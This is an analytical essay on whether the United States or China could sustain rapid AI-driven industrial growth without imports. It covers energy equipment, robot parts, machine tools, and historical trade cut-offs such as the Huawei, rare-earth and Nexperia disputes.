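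GE Vernova makes only some of its gas turbines in the United States. Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* reports that the company is dividing its new manufacturing capacity between South Carolina and France. If South Carolina produced half of the company's 30 GW in 2030 and the United States kept all of those turbines, they would add only a little over 1% to the country's generating capacity each year. The turbines' ceramic coatings also contain yttrium, a heavy rare earth that the United States does not refine.

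China is well behind in large gas turbines and has relied heavily on foreign designs. This matters much less to China because gas provides only about 3% of its electricity. Chinese factories make the boilers and steam turbines for the country's coal plants.

### Solar panels, batteries and reactors

Solar manufacturers purify silicon, slice it into wafers, turn the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into panels. China has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every step, and more than 95% for wafers. It is also the leading producer of inverters, which convert a panel's direct current into the alternating current the grid uses.

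The United States can assemble enough solar panels to meet its own demand, but it can't make enough of the cells that go into them. At the end of 2025 its factories could assemble more than 60 GW of panels a year, compared with about 43 GW installed that year, but could make only about 3 GW of silicon cells. First Solar, an American company, could make roughly another 10 GW of panels from cadmium telluride, which needs no silicon wafers. Together, the silicon cells and First Solar's panels would cover about 30% of American demand. To keep expanding, First Solar would need much more tellurium, most of which is a by-product of copper refining.

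Batteries store solar power for use at night. China makes about four-fifths of the world's battery cells and nearly all the lithium iron phosphate cells popular for grid storage. LG began making these cells in Michigan in 2025, and other American plants are following. Most of these plants still need imported electrode powders, and China refines most of the minerals in those powders.

Nuclear power would take longer to expand in either country, but China has a large lead. It has around 30 reactors under construction and forges its own pressure vessels, the thick steel containers that hold the fuel. The two newest large reactors in the United States, which started up in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, have vessels from South Korea. American forges can make parts for smaller reactors but would need much larger presses to make vessels this large.

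Both countries import most of their uranium. This is a less urgent problem than importing oil, because a reactor runs for 18 months or more between refuellings and a country can store several years' fuel in a small space. The United States would also need more enrichment plants, because it has only one large commercial plant, in New Mexico.

### Fuel

The United States produces more oil and gas than any other country, including about 13.6 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2025. Counting the liquids from gas wells, it produces more petroleum than it uses. It still imports crude, mainly from Canada, because many of its refineries run best on heavier oil than American shale wells provide. If trade stopped, refiners would have to adapt and might make less diesel for a while, but the country wouldn't run out of oil.

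Turbines and transformers would limit new American gas power well before fuel did. The United States produced roughly 150 billion cubic metres more gas than it used in 2025. If it stopped exporting that surplus, the gas could fuel about 100 GW of efficient power stations running around the clock. GE Vernova would need five years to build turbines for them at its 2026 rate, even if it sold to no one else.

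China mined about 4.8 billion tonnes of coal in 2025, more than half the world's output. It imported about a tenth as much and could replace those imports fairly easily. It also produces about 60% of the gas it uses, and could save most of the rest for industry and heating.

Oil is much harder for China to supply itself. It produces about 4.3 million barrels of crude a day and imports more than 11 million, so its own wells cover just over a quarter of its need. Electric vehicles are reducing demand, but lorries, ships, mining machines and chemical plants still use a lot of oil. Chinese plants can also make liquid fuels and chemicals from coal, but this takes a lot of capital and energy.

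Replacing imported oil with electricity would use up most of China's surplus power. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that one unit of energy from electricity can do the work of three from fossil fuels, because electric motors waste much less. On that assumption, replacing all of China's imported oil would take about 270 GW of continuous power, nearly all of the 280 GW that Goujon and colleagues expect to be available for data centres. The real figure would be lower, because chemical plants use some of the oil as a raw material. But China couldn't use the same electricity for both data centres and vehicles, and it would have to build the electric machines first.

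### Why energy limits a doubling economy

An economy that doubles every year needs twice as much energy each year, and must use part of its existing supply to build the new equipment.

Binder compares industries by payback time, which is how long an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from other industries. If this takes T years, the economy cannot grow faster than

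1 / T

per year. With present technology, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, at about six weeks, followed by electricity generation at about a month. Steelmaking takes less than three weeks. If solar panels supplied all the electricity and electricity replaced fossil fuels, the payback time for power generation would rise to 19 months. Growth could then be no higher than 0.64 a year, however quickly other industries could expand.

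An economy could grow faster by burning fossil fuels, but only for a few doublings. Binder estimates that the world has enough recoverable oil to duplicate its present stock of buildings and machines about once. An economy five times as large as today's would need more oil than remains. Gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size.

Coal would last longer, though burning it on that scale would do catastrophic damage to the climate. China's proved reserves would last about 30 years at its present output, but less than five if output doubled every year. The United States has larger reserves. Coal would also get more expensive as mines got deeper. China's mines already average 600 metres deep and get about 15 metres deeper each year, and costs roughly double between 200 and 1,000 metres. In the United States, surface mines in the Powder River Basin, mainly in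 Wyoming, produce coal for about $11 a short ton.

Binder also calculates the maximum growth rate with different energy supplies, assuming that one technology provides all the electricity.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 52 times |
| Solar without storage, 2030 costs | 0.68 | 12 months | 30 times |
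| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months | 18 times |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months | 12 times |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months | 9 times |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months | 6 times |

The row for solar without storage is unrealistic because the factories would have no power at night. A real grid would combine several sources and might do better than solar and batteries alone, but it would need transmission lines and backup that these calculations leave out.

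Better solar technology could eventually remove much of this limit. Binder sketches a lightweight system designed to last one year instead of 25, and finds that its energy supply could double in weeks. The system relies on perovskite tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing layers and are not yet in large-scale production. A country that already had a big solar industry could probably switch to such cells more easily.

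### Growing without imported equipment

If a country lost imports of solar panels, those already installed would keep working for decades, whereas a car or power station soon stops without fuel. A halt in trade would therefore threaten to stop oil-burning machines China already uses, while in the United States it would mainly prevent growth by cutting off panels and transformers.

The United States could add about 13 GW of solar panels a year from its own cells, which would increase its electricity supply by roughly half a per cent. China makes about 600 GW of panels a year, and installing them all at home would increase its supply by about 7%. Both increases are far below Binder's growth rate of 45% a year, so both countries would have to expand their factories greatly before solar could support a growth explosion.

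Higher costs would matter more for energy equipment than for a minor input such as gallium, because a growing economy would spend so much on this equipment. In the table, growth falls from 0.45 to 0.37 if solar and battery costs stay at their 2023 level instead of falling to the level expected for 2030. The expected savings partly depend on trade, because American developers buy many of their cells and batteries abroad. If a country had to use more expensive domestic ones, its growth might therefore be closer to 0.37, or lower if it couldn't yet make enough of them.

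The United States could postpone this problem by relying on gas and coal for the first few doublings. It would still need transformers, because almost all large power stations use them. Suppose American factories could supply a fifth of the large transformers the country needed, and both their output and the need for transformers doubled every year. The factories would never supply more than a fifth. If their output doubled every six months instead, they would catch up in a little over two years. Until then, the shortage would hold back growth in everything that needed new power.

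## Which country can build robots and machine tools without imports?

China is much closer than the United States to building robots and machine tools without imports. It makes most kinds of robot parts, and Chinese companies supply over half of the industrial robots installed there. But its factories still buy some precision parts and machine tools from Japan and Germany. The United States is strong in robot software and design, but it has no large maker of industrial robots and imports most robot parts.

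Robots and machine tools matter more than most products because they can help make more of themselves. Machine tools are the lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal into gears, shafts and housings for robots, pumps, turbines and other machine tools. Robots replace the people who run machine tools. A country that can make both can eventually build most of the other factories it lacks. Otherwise, it would have to stop expanding once it ran out of imported robots and machine tools.

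Robots already build robots in a few places. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes a plant in Guangdong where KUKA, a Chinese-owned German company, uses robots to finish a new robot every half hour. A KUKA director thinks the plant could cut this to one minute. Running around the clock, it would then make about 525,000 robots a year, close to the 600,000 installed worldwide in 2025.

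Making humanoids still takes a lot of human labour. *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026) describes a visit to Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers. The motor building had one or two automated lines, and people operated old-fashioned winding machines on the rest of the floor. Unitree has published a video of a humanoid doing assembly work there, but according to its share prospectus this is a pilot and assembly is mainly manual. All the company's machinery had a book value of about $1.7 million at the end of 2025, or around $50 for each robot it made that year. In the terms of Zaccone and colleagues' model, the number of new humanoids that each working humanoid produces is still close to zero.

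### The parts of a robot

Each actuator in a humanoid robot's joints contains a motor, bearings, a position sensor, a driver board that controls the current, and usually a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for force. McKinsey estimates that actuators account for 40–60% of the cost of parts, sensors for 10–20%, computing for 10–15%, and the frame and battery for 5–10% each. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body, and the latest version has another 50 in its hands.

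Many robot joints use strain-wave gears. An oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and presses the teeth on the outside of the cup against a rigid ring. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor moves the joint only a little. The number of motor turns for each turn of the joint is

N / (R − N),

where N is the number of teeth on the cup and R the number on the ring. With 200 and 202 teeth, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. The cup bends twice in every motor turn, or 6,000 times a minute at 3,000 revolutions, so a small flaw in the steel can crack it.

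Some humanoids also use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push or pull. McKinsey considers them even more likely than strain-wave gears to run short, because few companies make them and hardly anything can replace them under heavy loads.

The table combines shares of world capacity from McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* with companies and market shares, mostly from SemiAnalysis.

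| Part | China | Other countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo motors | Large producer | Yaskawa, Panasonic, Bosch, Siemens | Rockwell, about 7% of the market |
| Permanent magnets | 90% | Japan, 3% | 3% |
| Gearboxes for larger robot arms | Growing makers | Nabtesco (Japan), nearly 60% | Very few |
| Strain-wave gears | Leaderdrive | Harmonic Drive (Japan) | Harmonic Drive's plant in Massachusetts |
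| Roller screws | New makers | SKF (Sweden) and a few others | A few small makers |
| Precision bearings | 40% | Japan 25%, Germany 20% | Part of the remaining 15% |
| Position sensors | 40% | Japan 30%, Germany 15% | Part of the remaining 15% |
| Driver boards | 30% | Japan 20%, South Korea 15% | Part of the remaining 35% |
| Force sensors | Smaller makers | OnRobot (Denmark) | ATI Industrial Automation |
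| Battery cells | About 80% | South Korea, Japan | Growing, with imported materials |
| Main computer | Rockchip and others | | Nvidia designs, mostly made in Asia |

China makes at least some of everything here, so it would have plants to copy if trade stopped, but it does not make enough of everything to meet its own needs. It installs 59% of the world's industrial robots. If it needs a similar share of the world's precision bearings, its 40% of world capacity would meet about two-thirds of that need. The United States installs only about 6% of the world's robots, so a small share of the world's capacity for these parts might be enough for now, but it would need far more to build robots at China's rate.

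Assessments of Chinese precision parts differ. Goujon and colleagues cite the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which considers the strain-wave gears of Leaderdrive (also known as Green Harmonic) as good as Harmonic Drive's and 30% cheaper. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* says Chinese suppliers are still working to close a "precision gap". Both may be right if Leaderdrive is ahead of most other Chinese firms. For many jobs the gap would hardly matter. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in a robot's shoulder moves a hand a metre away by about 0.3 millimetres. That is harmless when stacking boxes but too much for fitting small electronic parts, unless cameras correct it.

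### Machine tools

Precision parts need precise machine tools, which are hard to build. A steel part one metre long grows by about 12 thousandths of a millimetre when it warms by one degree Celsius, which is more than the best gears and screws can tolerate. A good grinding machine therefore needs a rigid frame, a steady temperature and a controller that corrects the remaining errors.

China makes roughly a third of the world's machine tools by value, more than any other country. It can supply most of its own ordinary lathes and milling machines, but its factories still buy five-axis machines, which can tilt the tool or the part during cutting, and many of the most accurate grinders from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Many machines built in China also use controllers from Japan's Fanuc or Germany's Siemens. Without imports, China could keep using its foreign machines for years, since a good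 one can last for decades, but it would struggle to expand production of the best reducers and roller screws.

The United States makes less than a tenth of the world's machine tools and imports about half of those it buys. But it has some strong producers. Haas builds thousands of mid-range machines a year in California with its own controllers, Gleason makes gear-cutting and gear-grinding machines in New York, and Japan's Mazak has a large factory in Kentucky. Linear guides, the rails that a machine tool's moving parts slide along, could be a problem because the main suppliers McKinsey names are Germany's Bosch Rexroth, Taiwan's Hiwin and Japan's THK, though THK makes some of its guides in Ohio.

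Either country could improve on the machine tools it has. Skilled workers can make a machine more accurate than the one that cut its parts by repeatedly measuring its sliding surfaces and scraping off the high spots, but the work is slow and few people can do it. China's larger industry would give it more ordinary machines to start from, while the United States would have to expand from a much smaller base. If Japan and Germany supplied the United States, it would have little need to improve its machines this way or expand its own industry.

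### Industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and the United States almost 38,500. A growth explosion would need far more in either country. Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025) reports that American factories had 393,700 robots in 2024 and Chinese factories about five times as many. Doubling these stocks in a year would require five to six times China's 2025 installations and about ten times those of the United States.

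Chinese suppliers provided 195,000, or 55%, of China's new robots in 2025. A decade earlier, China imported nearly three-quarters of its robots. But *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese suppliers' share varies widely by industry.

| Industry in China | Share of robots from Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cars | 31% |
| Electronics | 59% |
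| Food and drink | 80% |
| Textiles and clothing | 100% |

Carmakers have used robots for decades and have long relationships with Japanese and European suppliers. They also need heavy, fast arms that can repeat a weld millions of times. These arms use large gearboxes, a product in which Nabtesco leads. Food and textile companies started to automate more recently and had fewer foreign suppliers to choose from.

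Foreign suppliers' strength in the car industry helps explain why Chinese suppliers' overall share fell from its 2024 level of 57%. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that carmakers installed 78,900 robots in 2025, 38% more than in 2024. If foreign suppliers kept 69% of that market, carmakers bought about 15,000 more foreign robots than the year before. That is nearly half of the increase in foreign suppliers' installations across all industries.

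The 55% figure probably understates how many robots China could build for itself, because the Federation counts robots by the supplier's nationality, not by where they are made. Foreign companies such as ABB, Fanuc and Yaskawa make robots in China. If trade stopped, Beijing could keep those factories running until they ran out of imported parts. Official output figures are even higher, but harder to interpret. CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild* reports that China made 71,547 robots in April 2025 alone. At that rate, it would make about 860,000 a year, well over twice what it installed in 2025. Exports account for some of the difference, and the official definition of a robot may be broader. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that Chinese companies have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases to get subsidies.

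The United States has no major company that mass-produces industrial robots, according to CSIS. ABB, a Swiss-Swedish company, assembles some in Michigan. American factories import most of their other robots and buy most of their servo motors, reducers and precision sensors from Japan, Germany and China.

### Humanoids

Estimates of humanoid production in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a world total of nearly 25,000, with China accounting for 78%. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Some counts may include robots on wheels, which Unitree leaves out of its own figure of 18,000 humanoids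 built by August 2026 (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026).

By all these counts, China makes far more humanoids than the United States. Tesla has the largest American plans. Zhou (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*, reports that the company is building a factory in Texas and eventually wants it to make 10 million robots a year, but sales are unlikely before 2027. Tesla has also been auditing Chinese suppliers. JPMorgan forecasts that the United States will make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids a year by 2030 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). IDC expects world shipments of just over 750,000 that year. If both forecasts were right, the United States would go from almost no production to about half of the world's in four years, which seems very optimistic.

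China leads in the number of humanoid robots, but not yet in the useful work they do. Chen reports that research and education provided three-quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial work less than 5%. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that many demonstrations still need a person to control the robot remotely. Some robots already do factory work, such as AgiBot's, which test tablets on a production line in Nanchang.

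Most of what is missing is software. CSIS finds that the United States leads the world in robotics research, talent and software, and most humanoid makers use Nvidia's Jetson computers. Chen heard that Unitree's chief executive had asked one of the company's robots, running OpenAI's GPT-6, to fetch a bottle of water from another room, and that it did so slowly.

Losing American software would still hurt China less than losing Chinese parts would hurt the United States. China has its own AI models, which Goujon and colleagues rate about as highly as American ones, and Unitree's G1 humanoid uses a Chinese main chip. American companies couldn't build robots without reducers, however good their software was.

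### The cost of avoiding Chinese parts

Goujon and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that Tesla's second-generation Optimus would cost $46,000 with Chinese parts and $131,000 without them. The table shows what this difference could mean, assuming that actuators make up half the cost of the cheaper robot and account for the entire $85,000 increase. It also uses Binder's example of a robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour.

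| | With Chinese parts | Without Chinese parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one robot | $46,000 | $131,000 |
| Actuators | $23,000 | $108,000 |
| All other parts | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| Time to earn back its cost | 9 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Lowest likely growth rate per year | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Doubling time at that rate | 11 months | 13 months |

The growth rates come from Binder's model, in which $30,000 robots and the computing to run them make new capacity 7.6% more expensive. The rates in the table assume that robots account for all of that increase, so they are somewhat too low. Robots that cost nearly three times as much would delay each doubling by only about two months, provided someone could supply the parts.

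The United States might not be able to build robots and machine tools without imports. The $131,000 robot contains no Chinese parts, but it could contain Japanese gears, German bearings and South Korean batteries. SemiAnalysis also says that many parts labeled "Made in USA" depend on Chinese components and materials, and it sees no large-scale alternative to them. The estimate therefore applies more to the United States with its allies than to the United States alone.

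American wages would also make robots more expensive to build in the United States until robots did the assembly. Labour was 8% of Unitree's costs in 2025. Chen estimates that it would be about 40% at American wages, making the robots about 50% more expensive.

### Is the United States missing the industry?

SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that only China is positioned to automate its manufacturing fully. Chinese firms can get parts cheaply and quickly, so they build more robots, find faults sooner and lower their costs further. SemiAnalysis estimates that a common type of robot arm costs 2.2 times as much to make in the United States as in China. It compares robots with drones, where each new version from the American company GoPro took weeks to go from California to Asian factories and back, while its Chinese competitor DJI could get any part it needed in Shenzhen within hours. Once robots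 build robots, SemiAnalysis expects China's advantage to grow until other countries can't catch up.

The case is convincing about parts and production volume, but it exaggerates how automated China already is. SemiAnalysis gives China 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. I-Connect007 puts the current figure at 166, which is lower than in the United States. China has about 2 million robots, so a figure of 470 would imply only 42 million manufacturing workers, while 166 implies 120 million, much closer to the real number. Unitree's factory is also a poor example of robots making robots cheaper. The company expects a new automated motor line to cut the labour in each motor by 57%, but the total cost of one robot model by only 1.7%.

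Chen concludes from this that Western companies will build the automated robot factories, because high wages give them more reason to. But American manufacturers have had that reason for decades, and CSIS finds that they install only about two-thirds as many robots as one would expect from their labour costs.

The best reply to SemiAnalysis is that America's allies already have much of what the United States lacks. Japan has Nabtesco, Harmonic Drive, Fanuc and Yaskawa, and Germany has Bosch and Siemens. *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up* (Zafar, 2026) cites a Taiwanese report that local firms will supply Tesla with strain-wave reducers and complete joints. Florida-based Jabil has agreed to manufacture humanoid robots for the American company Apptronik. These arrangements could supply a large industry if the allies also overcame their shortage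 of magnets. They would do little for the United States if it lost its allies' parts as well as China's.

### The wider manufacturing base

Factories that make cars, appliances and machinery could switch to making robots in an emergency, so the size of a country's whole manufacturing industry also matters. The table gives approximate figures for 2024, except for the robot figures, which are for 2025. The G7+ column includes the United States, and the G7+ robot figure leaves out a few smaller markets.

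| | United States | G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | $2.9 trillion | $8 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Steel | 80 million tonnes | 410 million tonnes | 1,000 million tonnes |
| Vehicles | 10.6 million | 43 million | 31 million |
| Industrial robots installed | 38,500 | 175,000 | 354,000 |

China's output ranges from 1.6 times that of the United States in manufacturing value added to about 12 times in steel. Value added is what manufacturers earn from sales minus what they spend on materials and services. American factories make many expensive products, such as aircraft and medicines, and prices are generally higher in the United States, so its share is larger in dollars than in tonnes. Physical output matters more for building machines as fast as possible. But steel output probably overstates China's advantage, because much of the steel goes into buildings.

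Vehicle production is a better guide to how many robots a country could build, since car factories already work with motors, castings, batteries and electronics. A car weighs about 1.5 tonnes and a humanoid about 60 kilograms. If American carmakers gave up a tenth of their output, they would free enough material, by weight, for about 26 million humanoids a year. But MP Materials' first magnet factory in Texas could supply magnets for only about 330,000 humanoids a year.

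## Where would a halt in trade hurt each country first?

A halt in trade would first stop US factories that build new machines, because they would run out of imported chips, magnets and other parts within weeks. US deliveries of finished AI accelerators would end about as quickly. Parts shortages would close some Chinese factories too, but China's first widespread shortages would be of metal ores and then oil. Data centres in both countries could keep running for much longer.

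Neither country has lost all its trade in modern times, so the best evidence comes from smaller cut-offs. Four since 2020 are particularly useful, two imposed by the United States and two by China.

### Huawei loses TSMC, 2020

In May 2020 the US government barred foundries anywhere in the world from using American tools to make Huawei's chips without a licence. Nearly every advanced foundry uses such tools, so the rule stopped TSMC from taking new orders from Huawei. TSMC could still deliver earlier orders until mid-September, and Huawei used those four months to stockpile chips.

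Huawei's stockpile of chips delayed the harm. The company shipped 240 million phones in 2019, 189 million in 2020 and only about 35 million in 2021. Losing TSMC as a supplier explains only part of this fall, because Huawei had also lost access to Google's apps in 2019 and sold its cheaper Honor brand in late 2020. According to Counterpoint Research, Huawei had used up its stock of self-designed phone processors by the third quarter of 2022, two years after TSMC's deliveries stopped.

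Huawei first replaced its lost supply with Qualcomm processors, which the US government allowed it to buy without 5G. A Chinese substitute took nearly three years. In August 2023, Huawei launched a phone with a 7nm processor that SMIC had made using imported lithography scanners. The American restriction is still in force.

### Six weeks without new design software, 2025

In late May 2025 the US government told the three big suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence. It lifted the restriction on 2 July, as part of a deal in which Beijing agreed to speed up exports of rare earths.

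No Chinese chip plant reported stopping production, and designers could keep using the software they already had. Synopsys later said the restriction had disrupted new design projects in China and hurt its own sales. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean offered alternatives, but six weeks was far too short to move a complex processor to new software. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a cut-off lasting several years.

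### The magnet controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025, in retaliation for American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths (including dysprosium) and magnets that contain them. It approved licences so slowly that magnet exports fell by roughly 75%, according to *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely* (2025).

Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week about five weeks after the controls began. Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* (2025) reports that a congressman blamed a shortage of minerals used in brake parts. In Fortune's *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is day to day* (2025), Ford's chief executive called its rare earth supply "hand-to-mouth". Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan on 26 May and planned to resume fully three weeks later, according to Japan Today (2025). CLEPA's *Urgent action needed as China's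 export restrictions on rare earths* (2025) reports that several European plants and production lines had also closed by early June.

Most carmakers keep two to four months' stock of rare-earth materials, according to SMM's *Rare Earth Export Controls in Place for Over Two Months*. Ford probably had to stop production sooner because a car needs all its parts, so the line stops as soon as one supplier runs out.

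Magnet makers started replacing the restricted elements with holmium, another rare earth. IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) points out that China announced controls on holmium as well in October. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, lists cruder options for carmakers, such as going back to older motors, leaving out adjustable seats, or having parts made in China to avoid importing the magnets separately.

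Exports recovered after the June deal. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths* (2026) finds that magnet shipments to the United States were only 22% lower in the year to April 2026 than in the year before. A much deeper shortage lasting a couple of months had closed car plants. Shipments of yttrium oxide, which manufacturers use in heat-resistant coatings, fell by about 75% in 2025 and only began to recover in March 2026.

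### The 0.1% rule

In October 2025 China extended its rare-earth export controls to goods made in other countries. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get the ministry's permission before exporting certain magnets, parts that contain them, and metals used to coat chips. The rule applied if the listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of an item's value, or if its maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. It was due to cover foreign-made goods from 1 December 2025.

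The threshold is low enough to cover robot parts. Suppose a $46,000 humanoid contains 90 grams of Chinese dysprosium, worth about $25 at 2025 export prices. That is only 0.05% of the robot's value. But if all its magnets are in actuators that cost $23,000, the dysprosium is 0.11% of their value, so a Japanese company would need China's permission to send those actuators to a factory in Texas.

The ministry said it would normally refuse military users. It would decide case by case on goods for making processors at 14nm or below, on the tools and materials for making them, and on AI research with possible military uses. This would have given Beijing considerable influence over trade between the United States and its allies. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) estimates that full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China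 at risk. Actual losses would probably be much smaller.

The part of the rule on foreign-made goods has never taken effect. China suspended the October controls for a year, until 10 November 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. It then extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Trade Alert's *China* entry lists 11 January as the new start date.

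China had also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It extended that suspension to 27 January 2027, but kept a separate ban on sales to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). The licensing system from April 2025 has stayed in place. Buyers who need a year or more to qualify another supplier therefore have only about two months' assurance at a time.

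### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as switches. A car may contain dozens or hundreds of these chips. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of the company, fearing that its technology would leave Europe. In early October, China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages and tests about 70% of the company's chips, according to AM 920 The Answer's *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling*.

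Carmakers had little time to adapt when China blocked Nexperia's chip shipments. *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers* (2025) reports that Nissan had enough chips to last until the first week of November. Honda halved production at a Canadian plant on 27 October (Caixin Global, *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain*, 2025). It closed its Mexican plant the next day (Transport Topics). Nexperia had only about 5% of the market for its type of car chip by revenue. Honda nevertheless expected chip shortages to reduce its profit by about $1 billion and its North American sales by 110,000 vehicles, according to SemiMedia.

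China announced on 1 November, again after the meeting between Trump and Xi, that it would ease the block. But the Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit refused to pay for them. Caixin Global had reported that the plant's wafers might last only one or two months. At the end of December, about two months later, Honda closed three factories in China for several days, then stopped or slowed production in Japan (Gülen (2025), in *Honda suspends Japan production over Nexperia chip shortage*).

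Each half of Nexperia then had to replace what the other had supplied. The Chinese half began looking for Chinese wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and started trial production with them in July and August 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Reaching trial production took about nine months, even though the chips are among the simplest on the market and experienced Chinese manufacturers helped.

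Nexperia's Dutch half expanded its packaging in Malaysia but still couldn't meet demand in November 2026 (CFi.CN's *Nexperia CEO称与中国业务复合仍有希望* (2026)). Its interim chief executive thinks it could still reunite with the Chinese half (TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026)). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from its Chinese owner and others (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

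### What determines the harm

The harm depends largely on how much of an input still arrives, how much stock buyers have and how long they need to qualify a substitute. Suppose a factory still gets a fraction f of its usual supply, has S months' stock and needs Q months to start using a substitute. The stock has to cover a shortfall of 1 − f each month. Once it runs out, output falls to f of its normal level. By the time the substitute is ready, the factory has lost

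(1 − f)Q − S

months of normal output, or nothing if the result is negative.

A factory that has three months' stock of an input and needs a year to get a substitute loses no output if a quarter of its supply stops. It loses three months' output if half the supply stops, and nine months' if all of it does. A partial cut-off can therefore seem almost harmless even when a complete one would be very damaging.

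Other suppliers help by keeping f above zero, and qualifying their product takes less time if they already make something similar. Huawei had a large stockpile but no legal alternative to TSMC with comparable technology. Honda could in principle buy simple chips from many companies, but it had too little stock to wait while it tested their products. *Chained to China* (2025), from the US Congress's advisory commission on China (USCC), also considers whether buyers can store an input. Gallium keeps for years, while photoresist and liquid helium do not.

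The formula works for inputs that go into every product, such as the magnets in a car, and for fuels and gases that machines need to run. Losing spare parts or replacement machines does harm over years. Losing new scanners or design software only slows growth at first, but a country trying to double its output every year would feel the effect almost immediately.

None of the four cut-offs was complete. Huawei could buy from Qualcomm, and carmakers could still get some magnets from China and Japan. American buyers got around China's antimony ban by importing through Thailand and Mexico. In three cases, the government that imposed the restriction eased it within a few months.

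A complete halt would remove all alternative foreign suppliers, so stocks of inputs that a country doesn't make would run out sooner. But the country would keep everything it now exports, and its government could ration scarce parts and accept substitutes that buyers would normally reject.

### The United States without any imports

The United States would still have most of its fuel, electricity and food. Its car plants would be among the first factories to stop, because Canadian and Mexican suppliers deliver many parts just before they are needed. When protesters blocked the bridge between Detroit and Windsor, Ontario, in February 2022, carmakers cut production within three days.

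In this table and the one for China, "documented" means that a past disruption caused a similar failure about as quickly. The other timings are inferences from stocks, storage lives and imports.

| Time after the halt | Likely failure in the United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Car plants run out of Canadian and Mexican parts | Documented in 2022 |
| 3–7 weeks | Factories run out of simple chips and magnets | Documented for cars in 2025, inferred for robots and machinery |
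| Weeks | Deliveries of new accelerators and high-bandwidth memory end | Inference |
| 1–3 months | Electronics and server factories run out of circuit boards | Inference |
| 3–12 months | Many new power stations and data centres lack transformers | Inference |
| 6–12 months | Advanced chip plants run out of usable photoresist | Inference from storage life |
| Under a year | Turbine makers run short of yttrium | Partly documented in 2025–26 |
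| Years | Scanners, robots and machine tools wear out without replacements | Inference |

For AI, the most important early loss would be finished accelerators, because the Arizona foundry's dies need imported memory. Companies could still install accelerators that had already arrived, so American computing power might grow for a few more months. It would then level off, and later decline as chips failed.

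A shortage of circuit boards would cause wider problems. USCC expects that losing Chinese boards alone would shut down electronics manufacturing in several American industries. A complete halt in trade would also cut off boards from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. American board makers could supply boards for the most urgently needed servers, but other manufacturers would have to go without.

The yttrium shortage gives a rough idea of how long a stockpile might last. Aerospace groups were warning of shortages in February 2026, ten months after China introduced its controls, while about a quarter of the usual supply was still arriving. If stocks made up the other three quarters for those ten months, they would last seven and a half months without imports. Jet-engine and gas-turbine makers would compete for the remaining yttrium.

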